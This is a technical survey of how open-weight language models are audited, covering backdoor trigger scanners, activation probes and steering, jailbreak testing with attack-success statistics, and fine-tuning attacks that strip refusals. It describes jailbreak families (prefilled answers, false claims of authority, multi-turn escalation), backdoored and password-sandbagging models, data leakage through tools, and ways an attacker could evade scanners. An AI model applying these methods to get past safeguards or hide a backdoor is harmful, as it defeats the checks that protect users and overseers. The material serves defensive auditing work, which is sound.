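Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, describes a strictly static scanner that ranks every token in the vocabulary using a statistic calculated from a fine-tuned model's weights, without running the model. In all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. This is an exception to the rule that nobody can read intent in weights. But the two models tested, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, are very small by current standards, and an attacker who trained against the method could push the trigger out of first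 place.

Most other scanners run the model, which makes them dynamic. The best documented is Microsoft's, which Bullwinkel and colleagues published in February 2026. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that poisoned them, and it needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or of what the trigger does. It works in four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the formatting marker that normally comes before a user's message. It collects 510 outputs under different settings, some of which may reproduce poisoned training examples.
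2. It looks for strings of text that recur in those outputs.
3. It puts pieces of these strings in front of ordinary prompts and gives each candidate x a score, L(x) = γA + δE + ζD, averaged over the prompts. A measures how much attention the model pays to the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt, E how varied its output is, and D how probable its normal answer remains. The Greek letters are weights for the three terms. A real trigger tends to lower all three, so the lowest scores are the most suspicious.
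4. It tests the ten best candidates and reports a backdoor if any of them changes the model's answers by more than a set amount.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models trained to give a fixed output and 5 of 6 trained to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few, the true rate could be as high as 21% at 95% confidence. The tested models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, so the 30-billion-parameter model is larger than any of them.

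Backdoors can also respond to inputs other than their exact trigger, so a scan can expose some of them without recovering the whole trigger. In one small model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could produce harmful answers. However, an attacker could train the model to ignore inputs that are merely similar to the trigger.

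The scanner is weaker when the trigger is a context or a meaning rather than a fixed phrase. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried Microsoft's approach on their own backdoor and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned data. Microsoft acknowledges that its scanner may miss some types of backdoor and recommends using it alongside other defences.

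False alarms can make a scanner useless even if it catches most backdoors. Tanveer's scanner labelled four of five backdoored models "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious". It also labelled all 17 clean models "suspicious", so an auditor learns almost nothing from that label.

### Running the model under observation

In an instrumented run, the auditor puts the model on an isolated machine with the tools that users would give it, along with dummy files and fake passwords. Software on the machine records each tool call with its arguments, each file that a program opens and each attempted network connection. The auditor then checks the log for actions that the task did not require. A model asked to summarise a contract, for example, does not need to open a password file or contact an unfamiliar server. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) demonstrated that a backdoored model can use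 its tools to leak a user's data. The log matters because the model's visible answer may look ordinary while this happens.

It helps to log the model's requests separately from what the machine did. Tanveer stresses that a correctly formatted tool request is not yet an action, because the surrounding software may reject it. A blocked request is still evidence against the model, since another user's software might allow it. Recording should begin before the model loads, because a network connection made during loading points to code in the files rather than behaviour learned in the weights. Even a complete log covers only what happened during the run, so it will not reveal a backdoor that stayed dormant.

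The auditor can also give the parent and child the same inputs and compare the results. Comparing answers is enough to find large changes, such as a loss of refusals. For smaller changes, the auditor compares the probabilities that the two models assign to each possible next token, usually with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

Here p and q are the parent's and child's probabilities for token x, and D is zero when they agree completely. For Tanveer's backdoored Phi-2, D averaged 0.000015 on the eight ordinary prompts. For two copies of GPT-2 that differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning, it was 0.0566, almost 4,000 times as large. A low divergence on ordinary prompts is therefore very weak evidence that a model has no backdoor.

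Haselhorst and colleagues compare activations instead, and their method does not require the true parent. They fine-tune a clean public model until its activations match the suspect's on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Because these prompts almost certainly do not include the trigger, the clean model learns only the suspect's normal behaviour, and the two should diverge on prompts related to the trigger. The researchers then rank 518 groups of test prompts by how far the models diverge, and a human auditor reads the top groups.

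One test model had a backdoor triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, and the method ranked prompts about Harry Potter first among 518 groups. Across eight backdoored models, the rankings scored between 0.40 and 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for random order. The method also worked on a model trained to do badly on multiple-choice tests unless the prompt contained a password. That makes it useful for auditing the 30-billion-parameter model, which would stay under the 30% ceiling and pass if it hid its hacking ability in the same way.

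Haselhorst and colleagues argue that an attacker cannot evade this method without spoiling the backdoor, but their results leave some doubt. In one evasion attempt, the Harry Potter group fell to 31st place while the backdoor still worked 48% of the time. An attacker might be satisfied with that success rate, and an auditor who read only the top ten groups would have missed the backdoor. The method was tested only on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and it is poor at locating triggers that are arbitrary strings, since no ordinary prompt resembles them. They also warn against treating a clean result as proof that a model is safe.

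### Reading activations

A linear probe is a simpler way to use activations. The auditor records the activations h for two contrasting sets of prompts and fits a formula, s = w·h + b, that gives one set high scores and the other low ones. The formula can then score new prompts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that MacDiarmid and colleagues used such probes in 2024 to catch sleeper agents, although the data used to fit the probes contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. The probes reached an AUROC above 99%, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), so a randomly chosen triggered prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen normal one more than 99% of the time.

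The result may not carry over to other model families or to a backdoor trained to evade a known probe. The auditor also needs some prompts that trigger the backdoor, because otherwise the probe has nothing to detect. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider this requirement unrealistic.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied harmless backdoors that switched a model from English to French or German. Some internal features separated triggered prompts from normal ones almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. An auditor who suppresses a feature because it responds to the trigger may therefore leave the backdoor working.

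Backdoors planted during pretraining may be even harder to detect. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined one such backdoor, a trigger that made the research model Gaperon-8B switch from English to French. Through the middle and later layers, probes for language still classified the text as English, so a check for signs of French there would have missed the switch. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) suggests that if such a backdoor works through the model's normal machinery, there may be no unusual activations to find. Most of the scanners described above were developed on models that researchers had backdoored by fine-tuning, so their detection rates could be lower for backdoors planted through poisoned web data.

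### Steering activations: an audit of eight models

Auditors can change activations as well as read them. To steer a model, they find a direction v in its activations that corresponds to a concept, such as complying with a harmful request, and add a multiple of it while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

Steering leaves the weights unchanged, and α sets its strength. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can also steer the model, so an open-weight model's safeguards need to withstand this form of tampering.

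*Breaking Bad* (Agarwal, Kaur et al., 2025) used steering to audit eight open models. It compared two methods for finding the steering vector v from contrasting prompts: Universal Steering, which uses labelled examples and alters every layer, and Representation Engineering, which alters only the most influential layers. If the steering strength α is too low, the model still refuses, and if it is too high, the model produces gibberish. The researchers searched between these limits for the α that gave the most compliant answers to ten harmful requests, then tested it on 100 others.

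| Model | Compliant answers, Universal Steering | Compliant answers, Representation Engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86% | 57% |
| Llama-3.3-70B (4-bit) | 91% | 83% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 94% | 76% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 2% | 59% |
| Qwen3-32B | 57% | 82% |
| Phi4-3.8B | 1% | 67% |
| Phi4-14B | 55% | 0% |

The two methods disagree so much on the Phi models that an auditor using only one of them could have judged either model safe. The two GPT-oss models also differ sharply, so an auditor cannot assume that a result for one size applies to another. The 0% for GPT-oss-120B means that the search found no strength at which the model stopped refusing without producing gibberish. A better search might find one. The result also has no bearing on fine-tuning.

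The percentages probably overstate how much useful help the models gave. xAI's Grok-4 wrote the harmful requests and also judged the answers, but only on whether the model complied. It counted one answer as compliant that, in effect, told a would-be counterfeiter to use a fake bill. These figures are not comparable with an attack success rate that counts only usable answers. With 100 requests per model, differences of a few points, such as 94% against 91%, could also be due to chance.

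### Matching faults to checks

| Fault | Check most likely to reveal it | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious code in a model file | A file scanner, followed by loading the file in an instrumented environment | Every file in the repository and a scanner that supports its format |
| Files that differ from the audited version | Hash comparison | The audited hashes, from a trusted source |
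| A parent model that the developer did not disclose | Weight comparison with likely parents | The weights of those models |
| A small edit to a known model | Weight comparison with the parent | A clean parent in the same numerical format |
| A backdoor with a fixed trigger phrase | A trigger scanner such as Microsoft's | The weights and the model's chat format |
| A backdoor that responds to a topic or attitude | Activation comparison with a matched clean model | A clean public model and a broad set of prompts |
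| A backdoor that fine-tuning activates | Repeated backdoor checks after fine-tuning | Several fine-tuned versions |
| Poisoned data from the first stage of training | Training-data records and several different scanners, none of them reliable alone | Access to the data and its sources |
| Data leaks through tools | Logs of tool calls and network connections | Realistic tasks, dummy files and fake passwords |
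| Refusals that fail when someone alters the activations | Steering with at least two methods | The weights and a judge that checks whether answers are usable |

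## Automated jailbreak testing

The first condition in the developer's claim is that, with five attempts at each of 400 harmful requests, at most 29 requests get a usable harmful answer. The share that do is the attack success rate. It depends on which requests the testers choose, how they disguise them, how often they try and who decides whether an answer is usable, so a rate published without these details is almost impossible to interpret.

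The testers search for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get the model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. They change only the model's inputs, not its weights. Software does most of the testing because the plan requires 2,000 attempts on the original model and another 2,000 on each fine-tuned version.

### Choosing the requests

The harmful requests should match the threat in the claim. For network intrusion, they should cover the stages of an attack, such as getting into a network, stealing passwords and avoiding detection. Some should be tasks that require tools, because a model may refuse to answer a harmful question but still carry out a similar task. In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Ajay Agarwal (2026) ran Moonshot AI's open-weight model Kimi K3 on StrongREJECT, a fixed public set of 313 harmful prompts. It scored 0.048 on a scale from 0 (safest) to 1. But the joint assessment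 by CAISI and AISI, published by the US standards agency NIST, found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop exploits (programs that take advantage of security flaws) when it worked as an agent.

Public test sets make models easier to compare, but developers can train on them, and they become less useful over time. Stanford AIMS's *JailbreakBench* page lists that benchmark as saturated, so it no longer distinguishes well between models. An auditor should therefore write many of the test requests privately and report results for public and private requests separately.

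A model that refused everything would pass a test made up only of harmful requests, so the test must also include benign look-alikes, which resemble harmful requests but are innocent, such as a network administrator's question about scanning the office network. When Ajay Agarwal ran Kimi K3 directly from its weights, it refused 4% of benign look-alikes and 86.5% of unsafe requests. Through Moonshot's own service, it refused 70% and 98%. The service returned an empty answer to most of the benign prompts, which Agarwal attributes to the company's filter. This is one person's unreviewed audit, some figures in its appendix do not match the text, and the model's reasoning mode was on in one test and off in the other. But the difference is large enough to show that a provider's filter can greatly change the result.

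### Families of attack

| Family | How it works | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Single-turn | One message disguises the request, for example with a fictional setting or a false claim of authority | A chat window |
| Multi-turn | A conversation starts harmlessly and moves towards the request, or splits it into innocent-looking parts | A chat window |
| Model-written | Another language model writes an attack, reads the answer and tries again | Access to both models |
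| Prefilled answer | The attacker writes the opening of the model's answer, and the model continues from there | The weights, or a service that permits it |
| Optimised | Software searches for text that makes a compliant answer more probable | The weights |

An optimised attack often looks like gibberish. The software uses the weights to calculate which small changes to the text would make the model more likely to comply, and keeps the ones that work. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) note that human testers often miss such inputs, but have found strategies that automated methods do not find on their own, such as putting a request in the past tense. The plan should therefore include attacks from both sources. Text optimised against one model often works on others, so an attacker can develop it on an open-weight model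 and use it against a hosted one.

Anyone who downloads the 30-billion-parameter model can use all five families. A test confined to chat messages would leave out two of them.

### What the tools automate

garak is a free tool for running tests of this kind. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024), in *garak*, compare it to a network scanner, which sends messages to the computers on a network and analyses the replies. It has four main parts:

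- Generators connect garak to the model under test, whether it runs on the tester's machine or on a company's service.
- Probes send prompts, up to thousands in a run, and each probe looks for one kind of weakness. The collection includes known jailbreaks, requests for malicious code and attempts to extract training data.
- Buffs vary the prompts, for instance by paraphrasing or encoding them.
- Detectors score the answers, using either keywords or trained classifiers.

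garak also logs every prompt, answer and score, and keeps a separate list of the failures. Because a fixed list of prompts covers only a small part of what users might type, it can also use an attacking model to hold a conversation with the target. Its developers trained that model on dialogues that had made other models fail.

Derczynski and colleagues designed garak to explore a model's weaknesses. It is less suited to deciding whether a model passes an audit. Its keyword detectors are fragile because each checks for words that a particular known jailbreak tends to produce. The auditor still has to write requests for the threat in question, set the number of attempts and check the scores.

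The research non-profit FAR.AI has automated more of the search for new attacks. Its researchers broke known jailbreaks into their basic elements, used software to recombine them, and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four closed models (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). They looked for universal jailbreaks, defined as attacks that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. They found hundreds for the two weakest models and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Estimated attack costs ranged from $58 to over $14,000.

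Auditors should report universal jailbreaks separately from the average success rate. One disguise that works on 100 requests is more dangerous than 100 disguises that each work on one, because somebody can post it online for everyone else to copy, and attackers don't have to find a new disguise for each request. FAR.AI cautions that the absence of a known universal jailbreak does not certify a model as secure, and it held back some of its attacks.

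### How many attempts to allow

If each attempt has a probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each jailbreak attempt has an independent 0.3% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 1.5% over five attempts, 26% over 100 and 95% over 1,000. Someone who runs a script overnight can therefore still jailbreak a model that refuses almost every time.

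Real attempts are not independent, though, and the formula can be wrong in either direction. It overstates the danger of simple repetition because some requests get through much more easily than others. Suppose the average success rate is 0.3% because half the requests succeed 0.6% of the time and the other half never do. After 1,000 attempts at each request, about 50% of the requests will have succeeded at least once, instead of the 95% given by the formula. If three requests in 1,000 always succeed and the rest never do, the rate stays at 0.3% no matter how often testers repeat them. Panfilov and colleagues cite Hughes and colleagues, who found that success followed a power law as attempts increased, and Schaeffer and colleagues, who showed how this pattern can arise when each request follows the exponential formula with its own p.

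The formula understates the danger from an attacker who learns from earlier attempts. Someone who notices that one way of disguising a request got a partial answer will improve it, so the tenth attempt is more likely to succeed than the first. Testers therefore cannot reliably calculate the result of 1,000 attempts from the result of five. They should run a subset of the requests many more times and report the success rate at several points, such as 1, 5, 25 and 1,000 attempts.

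A model can still be vulnerable even if every jailbreak attempt in a test fails. If the true success rate is 1%, there is about a 5% chance that 300 independent attempts will all fail. Zero successes in 300 attempts therefore shows only that the rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. For other sample sizes, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts.

An upper limit on the jailbreak success rate is valid only if each trial is a separate request. Testing 60 requests five times each makes 300 attempts, but if the model responds the same way to every repetition of a request, they provide no more information than 60 trials. If no attempt succeeds, the 95% upper limit is then about 5%.

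### Scoring the answers

People cannot comfortably read thousands of answers for every version of a model, so testers usually have a judge model score them. A judge's sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless answers that it correctly passes. Suppose the sensitivity is 90%, the specificity is 97% and 1% of the answers are really harmful:

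Reported rate = 0.90 × 1% + 0.03 × 99% ≈ 3.9%

The reported rate is almost four times the true rate, and about three quarters of the flagged answers are harmless. When most answers are harmful, the reported rate is too low instead. With the same judge, a true rate of 90% would appear as about 81%.

If the testers know how often the judge is wrong, they can correct the result:

True rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

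To estimate those error rates, people have to label a sample of answers without seeing the judge's scores. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) recommends reporting the judge's precision and recall on such a sample, along with a corrected success rate. Recall means sensitivity, and precision is the share of flagged answers that are harmful. Testers should not reuse one model's precision for another, because precision depends on how often harmful answers occur. The judge in the example above has a precision of 23%, but it would be 97% if half the answers were harmful.

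Testing each request several times makes false alarms much more common. If the judge wrongly flags 3% of harmless answers, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of five harmless answers 14% of the time. Across 400 requests with five attempts each, that would produce about 56 apparent failures, so the 30-billion-parameter model could exceed its limit of 29 failures without giving any harmful answers.

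People therefore need to read every flagged answer, about 60 out of 2,000 for a harmless model, and a random sample of the rest to find what the judge missed. If they read 300 unflagged answers and find none harmful, up to about 1% of the unflagged answers, or roughly 19, could still be harmful. If the testers have already confirmed more than ten failures, the total could then exceed 29, so they would have to read a larger sample.

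Readers should also record separately whether the model complied and whether its answer would have helped. Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations* reports that Mindgard, a security-testing company, got two Kimi models to discuss biological weapons but did not establish whether the information would work. This is evidence only that the models failed to refuse.

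An answer can contain text that misleads the judge, so Gao recommends attacking the judge as part of the test. Testers should keep every answer so that someone with a better judge can rescore it.

### Cisco's tests

*Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, November 2025) reports Cisco's test of eight open-weight models. Cisco sent each model 1,024 single prompts, drawn at random from a private collection. For the multi-turn test, it started from 96 harmful goals and used five strategies, such as gradual escalation and role-play, in conversations that averaged 5 to 10 turns. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the attacks and scored the answers.

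| Model | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | 22.0% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 16.7% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 12.7% | 86.2% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 18.1% | 79.7% |
| Phi-4 | 6.4% | 54.2% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.4% | 48.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6.4% | 39.7% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 15.3% | 25.9% |

Every model did 1.7 to 8.5 times worse in conversation than on single messages (2 to 10 times in the report's summary), so a developer who tested only single messages would have badly underestimated the problem. The exact figures are less reliable. Chang and colleagues count 499 conversations "across all models", which could mean only about 62 each, with a margin of error of around 12 percentage points. They also acknowledge that the scoring may include false positives and negatives.

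Cisco sells security products for AI systems, used one of them to run the test, and recommends that companies buy this kind of protection. Its explanations of the results need particular care. It attributes the small gap between Gemma's two scores to Google's emphasis on safety, but Gemma 3 1B has only about a billion parameters, and some of the model's apparent resistance may come from being unable to give useful answers.

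Cisco later retested GPT-OSS-20B and reported success rates of 14.2% for single-turn attacks and 79.6% for multi-turn attacks, about twice the earlier figures. The published weights had not changed, so the difference must come from how Cisco ran or scored the tests, but the company does not explain it. Because one company got both 40% and 80% for the same model, a 50% rate from one vendor and a 60% rate from another are not a good reason to choose one model over the other.

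Multi-turn attacks succeed more often than single prompts against some models and less often against others. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models for Cisco, using 2,006 single prompts per model and 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total. The attack success rate for Gemini 3 Pro was 18% in single-turn tests and 73% in multi-turn tests, but for three Amazon models the multi-turn rate was lower, in one case by almost 35 percentage points. The multi-turn rate for Grok 4.1 Fast was 45 points lower with its reasoning mode on. An auditor therefore needs to run both kinds of test for each setting that users can change.

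### FAR.AI's tests of DeepSeek and Kimi

In May 2026, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, reported on FAR.AI's tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model. It refused every direct request for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks or terrorism. The researchers then tried three attacks through DeepSeek's own service:

| Attack | Success rate | Attacker's time |
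|---|---|---|
| A public jailbreak written for an earlier DeepSeek model | 100% | 15 minutes |
| A false claim of special authority | 99.6% | 45 minutes |
| A prefilled answer | 99.6% | 150 minutes |

The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so the attacks did not work by impairing it. Struppek and colleagues do not report the number of requests or how they scored the answers, which makes it impossible to calculate a margin of error for the percentages. Even so, the difference from the direct requests is too large for ordinary scoring errors to explain.

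A fixed set of prompts would have missed this vulnerability. Ajay Agarwal gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro a StrongREJECT score of 0.032, which is slightly lower, and so safer, than Kimi K3's. FAR.AI's most damaging attack was also the easiest to anticipate, because someone had already posted it on social media for the previous model. One of a tester's first steps should be to try known jailbreaks for the model's predecessors.

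FAR.AI found the same weakness in a newer model six months later. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 24, 2026, saying that it had reduced the model's hacking ability and planned to publish the weights, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). In Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine's *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (2026), the model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests. When the researchers started every answer with the same short text, the model gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests.

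At a success rate of 0.3% per attempt, an attacker repeating a direct request would need about 230 independent attempts for a 50% chance of at least one success. With the prefilled answer, one attempt was nearly always enough. Testers with a limited number of attempts will therefore usually learn more by trying another family of attack than by repeating the same one.

If Moonshot did reduce the model's hacking ability, the model may be less useful in a cyberattack than its 99.4% compliance rate suggests. Checking this requires tasks with a testable result, such as whether an exploit runs.

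### Stronger attackers and stronger targets

When one language model attacks another, the result depends heavily on which is more capable. Panfilov and colleagues tested over 600 pairs of attacker and target, with 29 targets in total. They first fine-tuned the attackers to remove their refusals, because safety-trained models usually decline to attack others. The attackers used four published methods on 50 harmful requests, and a request counted as a success if any of up to 25 attempts produced a harmful answer.

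The researchers measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects. If the attacker scores a and the target scores t, the capability gap is:

δ = logit(a) − logit(t), where logit(x) = ln[x / (1 − x)]

A positive gap means that the attacker is more capable. The median trend across the targets, leaving out a few early Llama models that fitted poorly, was:

logit(attack success rate) = 1.73δ − 0.79

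When the attacker and target have equal scores, the predicted success rate is about 31%. It rises to 71% if the attacker scores 80% and the target 60%, and falls to 8% if those scores are reversed.

The early Llama models were much harder to jailbreak than their exam scores suggest. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that the models' safety training was responsible, although the Llama 2 models also refused some harmless requests. Later Llama models returned to the general trend. A developer can therefore make a model more resistant than the trend predicts, but the benign look-alikes are needed to show how often the model refuses harmless requests as a result.

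A weak attacker will probably make a model look safer than it is. Cisco used GPT-3.5 Turbo, already an old model in 2025, as its attacker, so its results may understate what a current attacker could achieve. For the 30-billion-parameter model, the testers should remove the refusals from the strongest open-weight model they can run and use that as the attacker. They should repeat the test when a much stronger open-weight model comes out, even if the audited model has not changed.

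Auditors can save money on the judge that guides the attack. In a test with two attackers, Panfilov and colleagues found that a better judge helped pick the single most promising prompt, but made almost no difference when all 25 attempts counted. The final scoring still needs an accurate judge, which should be separate from the one that guided the attack.

The same study forecasts that human testers will become less effective as models surpass them. FAR.AI's results are a reason for caution about that forecast, because a public jailbreak that took 15 minutes to apply succeeded every time against DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much newer model than those in the study. The curve covers four ways of having a model write attacks, which don't include reusing a public jailbreak or prefilling an answer.

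### Testing safeguards that people can remove

Anyone with a model's weights can train away its resistance to jailbreaks, so measuring that resistance may seem pointless. FAR.AI's *Illusory Safety* (2025) found that fine-tuning could remove it from a DeepSeek model and from the models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then let customers fine-tune. Attackers can also combine fine-tuning with jailbreaks through jailbreak-tuning, which trains a model to comply with a particular jailbreak.

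But the business user's customers can only type messages to the firm's chatbot, so the attack success rate directly measures how easily they could misuse it. The firm should repeat the test with its own instructions and filters in place, since Cisco expects these to lower the rate considerably.

The test is also useful to a company that hosts a model, because the company can block a jailbreak once it knows about it. But Struppek and colleagues point out that a shared jailbreak can keep working indefinitely on downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

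A low attack success rate does not show the worst that someone could do with the model, because the novice, the skilled individual and the funded team can all remove the refusals. A high rate is more informative. If a public jailbreak gets usable help in 15 minutes, the novice does not need a tool for removing refusals, and the developer can learn this before paying for any fine-tuning.

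## Testing whether safeguards survive fine-tuning

The developer of the 30-billion-parameter model promises only that its refusals will survive fine-tuning by the business user, so testing that promise requires fine-tuning the model on ordinary company data. Harsher attacks are still worth running if the developer also claims that a defence makes the refusals hard to remove, or if it plans to sell hosted fine-tuning.

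### The test loop

The auditor starts by measuring two things in the original model: harmful compliance, meaning how often and how usefully it answers harmful requests, and ability on ordinary tasks. The auditor then works through a loop:

1. Modify the model with one method and one group of settings, such as the number of training steps and the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights.
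2. Give the modified model the harmful requests and score its answers.
3. Repeat the ability test to see whether the modification damaged the model.
4. Change the settings, go back to the original weights and try again.

The result depends heavily on the fine-tuning settings. If the learning rate is too low, the refusals survive, and if it is too high, the model can no longer write coherent text. Finding the refusals intact under one group of settings is therefore very weak evidence that they would survive others.

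An auditor can always try another fine-tuning setting, so the plan has to fix the number of attempts in advance. The best result is a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve. The auditor should publish the results of every attempt, not just the best one, because an attack that works in 35 of 40 attempts takes much less skill than one that works in only one. The best of 40 results is also probably slightly inflated by luck, so the auditor should retest that version of the model on requests that weren't used to choose it.

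### Nine attacks

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) builds this loop into a free toolkit and runs it with nine attacks. It measures harmful compliance with StrongREJECT, which scores a refusal 0 and other answers up to 1, depending on how specific and convincing they are. A score of 0.8 therefore does not mean 80% of the requests got a harmful answer.

| Modification | What the tester does | Mean score across models |
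|---|---|---|
| Harmless fine-tuning (two attacks: full and LoRA) | Trains on innocent text, as an ordinary customer might | Lower than for harmful fine-tuning |
| Harmful full fine-tuning | Trains all the weights on harmful requests with compliant answers | 0.82 |
| Harmful LoRA | Does the same with a small set of added parameters | 0.81 |
| Multilingual fine-tuning | Uses harmful examples in another language, here French | 0.76 |
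| Jailbreak-tuning, competing objectives | Trains the model to obey a jailbreak that plays helpfulness off against safety | 0.84 |
| Jailbreak-tuning, backdoor | Trains the model to comply when a trigger is present | 0.79 |
| Jailbreak-tuning, style | Trains the model to comply when the request includes an innocent instruction about style | 0.76 |
| Embedding attack | Leaves the weights alone and alters the numbers that represent the input inside the model | Comparatively low for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters |

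The multilingual attack works because a model's refusals in different languages depend partly on the same internal features, so training in one language can weaken refusals in others. An auditor who screens only English training data could miss the attack.

### Refusals lost by accident

Customer-support datasets contain few or no refusals, so fine-tuning on them does nothing to preserve a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Changes that improve the support replies can weaken that tendency.

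Hossain and colleagues used passages from books as harmless data. Fine-tuning on these passages still made the models more harmful, with little loss of ability. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 after the two attacks that used harmless data. But the researchers reported results from the most damaging settings they found in 40 attempts, so 0.35 is closer to the worst accident a customer could have than to a typical one.

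For the business user, the auditor should use data like the firm's own and settings that a real customer would choose, including the defaults in popular fine-tuning software. The auditor also has to set the number of fine-tuned versions in the plan, because every version must stay within the limit of 29 harmful answers in 400 requests. If the true rate were 6% in every version, a single version would exceed the limit about one time in eight. With ten versions, the chance that at least one would exceed it is over 70% if their results are independent.

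### What TamperBench found

The 21 models in the main experiment had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters and came from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Five of them were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with published defences against jailbreaks or tampering. For every attack except the embedding attack, software ran 40 trials on each model, using earlier results to choose the next settings. The embedding attack needed seven to eight times as many computing resources per run, so Hossain and colleagues used one fixed group of settings for it.

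They then chose the most harmful version that had kept most of its ability. If H(a, s) is the harmfulness score after attack a with settings s, U(a, s) is the modified model's score on the MMLU-Pro exam, and U₀ is the score before the attack, the result for each attack is:

H*(a) = the highest H(a, s) for which U(a, s) ≥ 0.9 U₀

The worst-case score is the highest H*(a) across all the attacks, and the average score is the mean of H*(a) across the malicious ones. Every model's worst-case score exceeded 0.74. The undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters had worst-case scores between 0.86 and 0.90 and average scores between 0.82 and 0.85.

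The worst-case score matters more for open weights, because people share altered models. The average gives some idea of how long an attacker would have to search, and it is more useful for a hosted service, where each failed attempt costs money and gives the provider another chance to notice the attack. Even the average assumes a competent attacker, since it uses the best settings found for each attack.

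The auditor has no reason to expect the 30-billion-parameter model's size to protect it. In a smaller experiment with 30 trials per attack, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 after harmful LoRA training and 0.88 after jailbreak-tuning. Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93 after harmful LoRA training, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version. Very small models refused about as often as larger ones, and scored lower mainly because their harmful answers were vaguer and less convincing.

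The choice of judge also changes the scores. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.85 across the malicious attacks when GPT-4o mini scored the answers and 0.76 when a fine-tuned Gemma model did. A pass mark of 0.8 would therefore mean little unless the plan also specified the judge.

### Why the ability cap matters

Without the cap, the search can find settings that severely damage the model. When Hossain and colleagues searched only for the highest harmfulness score, full fine-tuning cut Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. Guessing would score about 10%, since each question has ten options. The damaged model would comply with almost any request, but its help would be of poor quality to a criminal.

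Hossain and colleagues used 560 of the exam's questions, so a score of 45% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, nearly as large as the 4.5-point loss the cap allows. Comparing the same questions before and after the attack reduces the error, but whether a borderline version counts can still depend on chance.

A general exam such as MMLU-Pro may also miss changes in the ability that matters. When the MMLU-Pro score fell by at least 10%, scores for following instructions, conversation, mathematics and coding usually did too. But the score on a test of biology research skills did not move with MMLU-Pro at all. For the 30-billion-parameter model, the auditor should therefore apply the cap to hacking tasks as well as a general exam.

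### Jailbreak-tuning a hosted model

Jailbreak-tuning is most useful to an attacker whose training data must pass a provider's checks. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, the research behind FAR.AI's earlier warning about fine-tuning services, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) attacked models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic through the companies' own services or their cloud partners'. GPT-4o scored about 0.35 on StrongREJECT after fine-tuning on plain harmful examples, and 0.7 or more when the examples included an innocent style instruction. The competing-objectives version scored close to the maximum on nearly every model.

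The attacks mostly left the models' abilities intact. Three of the four OpenAI models tested on MMLU, an older general exam, scored about the same after jailbreak-tuning. The fourth, GPT-4.1 mini, got worse after every kind of fine-tuning. A fine-tuning job on a hosted service cost $50 on average. Newer models have since replaced all of these, and providers may have improved their checks, so the study does not show how well current services would resist these attacks.

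In TamperBench, competing-objectives jailbreak-tuning was the most harmful attack on 14 of the 21 models, but its mean score was only 0.02 above that of plain harmful fine-tuning. The gap is probably small because nobody screens the training data for an open-weight model. An attacker can train on harmful examples alone, and a cleverer method then adds little.

Checking a finished model only with plain requests could miss jailbreak-tuning, so the auditor should test each tuned version both with and without the addition used in training. Murphy and colleagues found that jailbreaks which worked better as ordinary prompts tended to do more damage after tuning. They had few data points, but the auditor can reasonably start with whatever worked best in the automated jailbreak tests.

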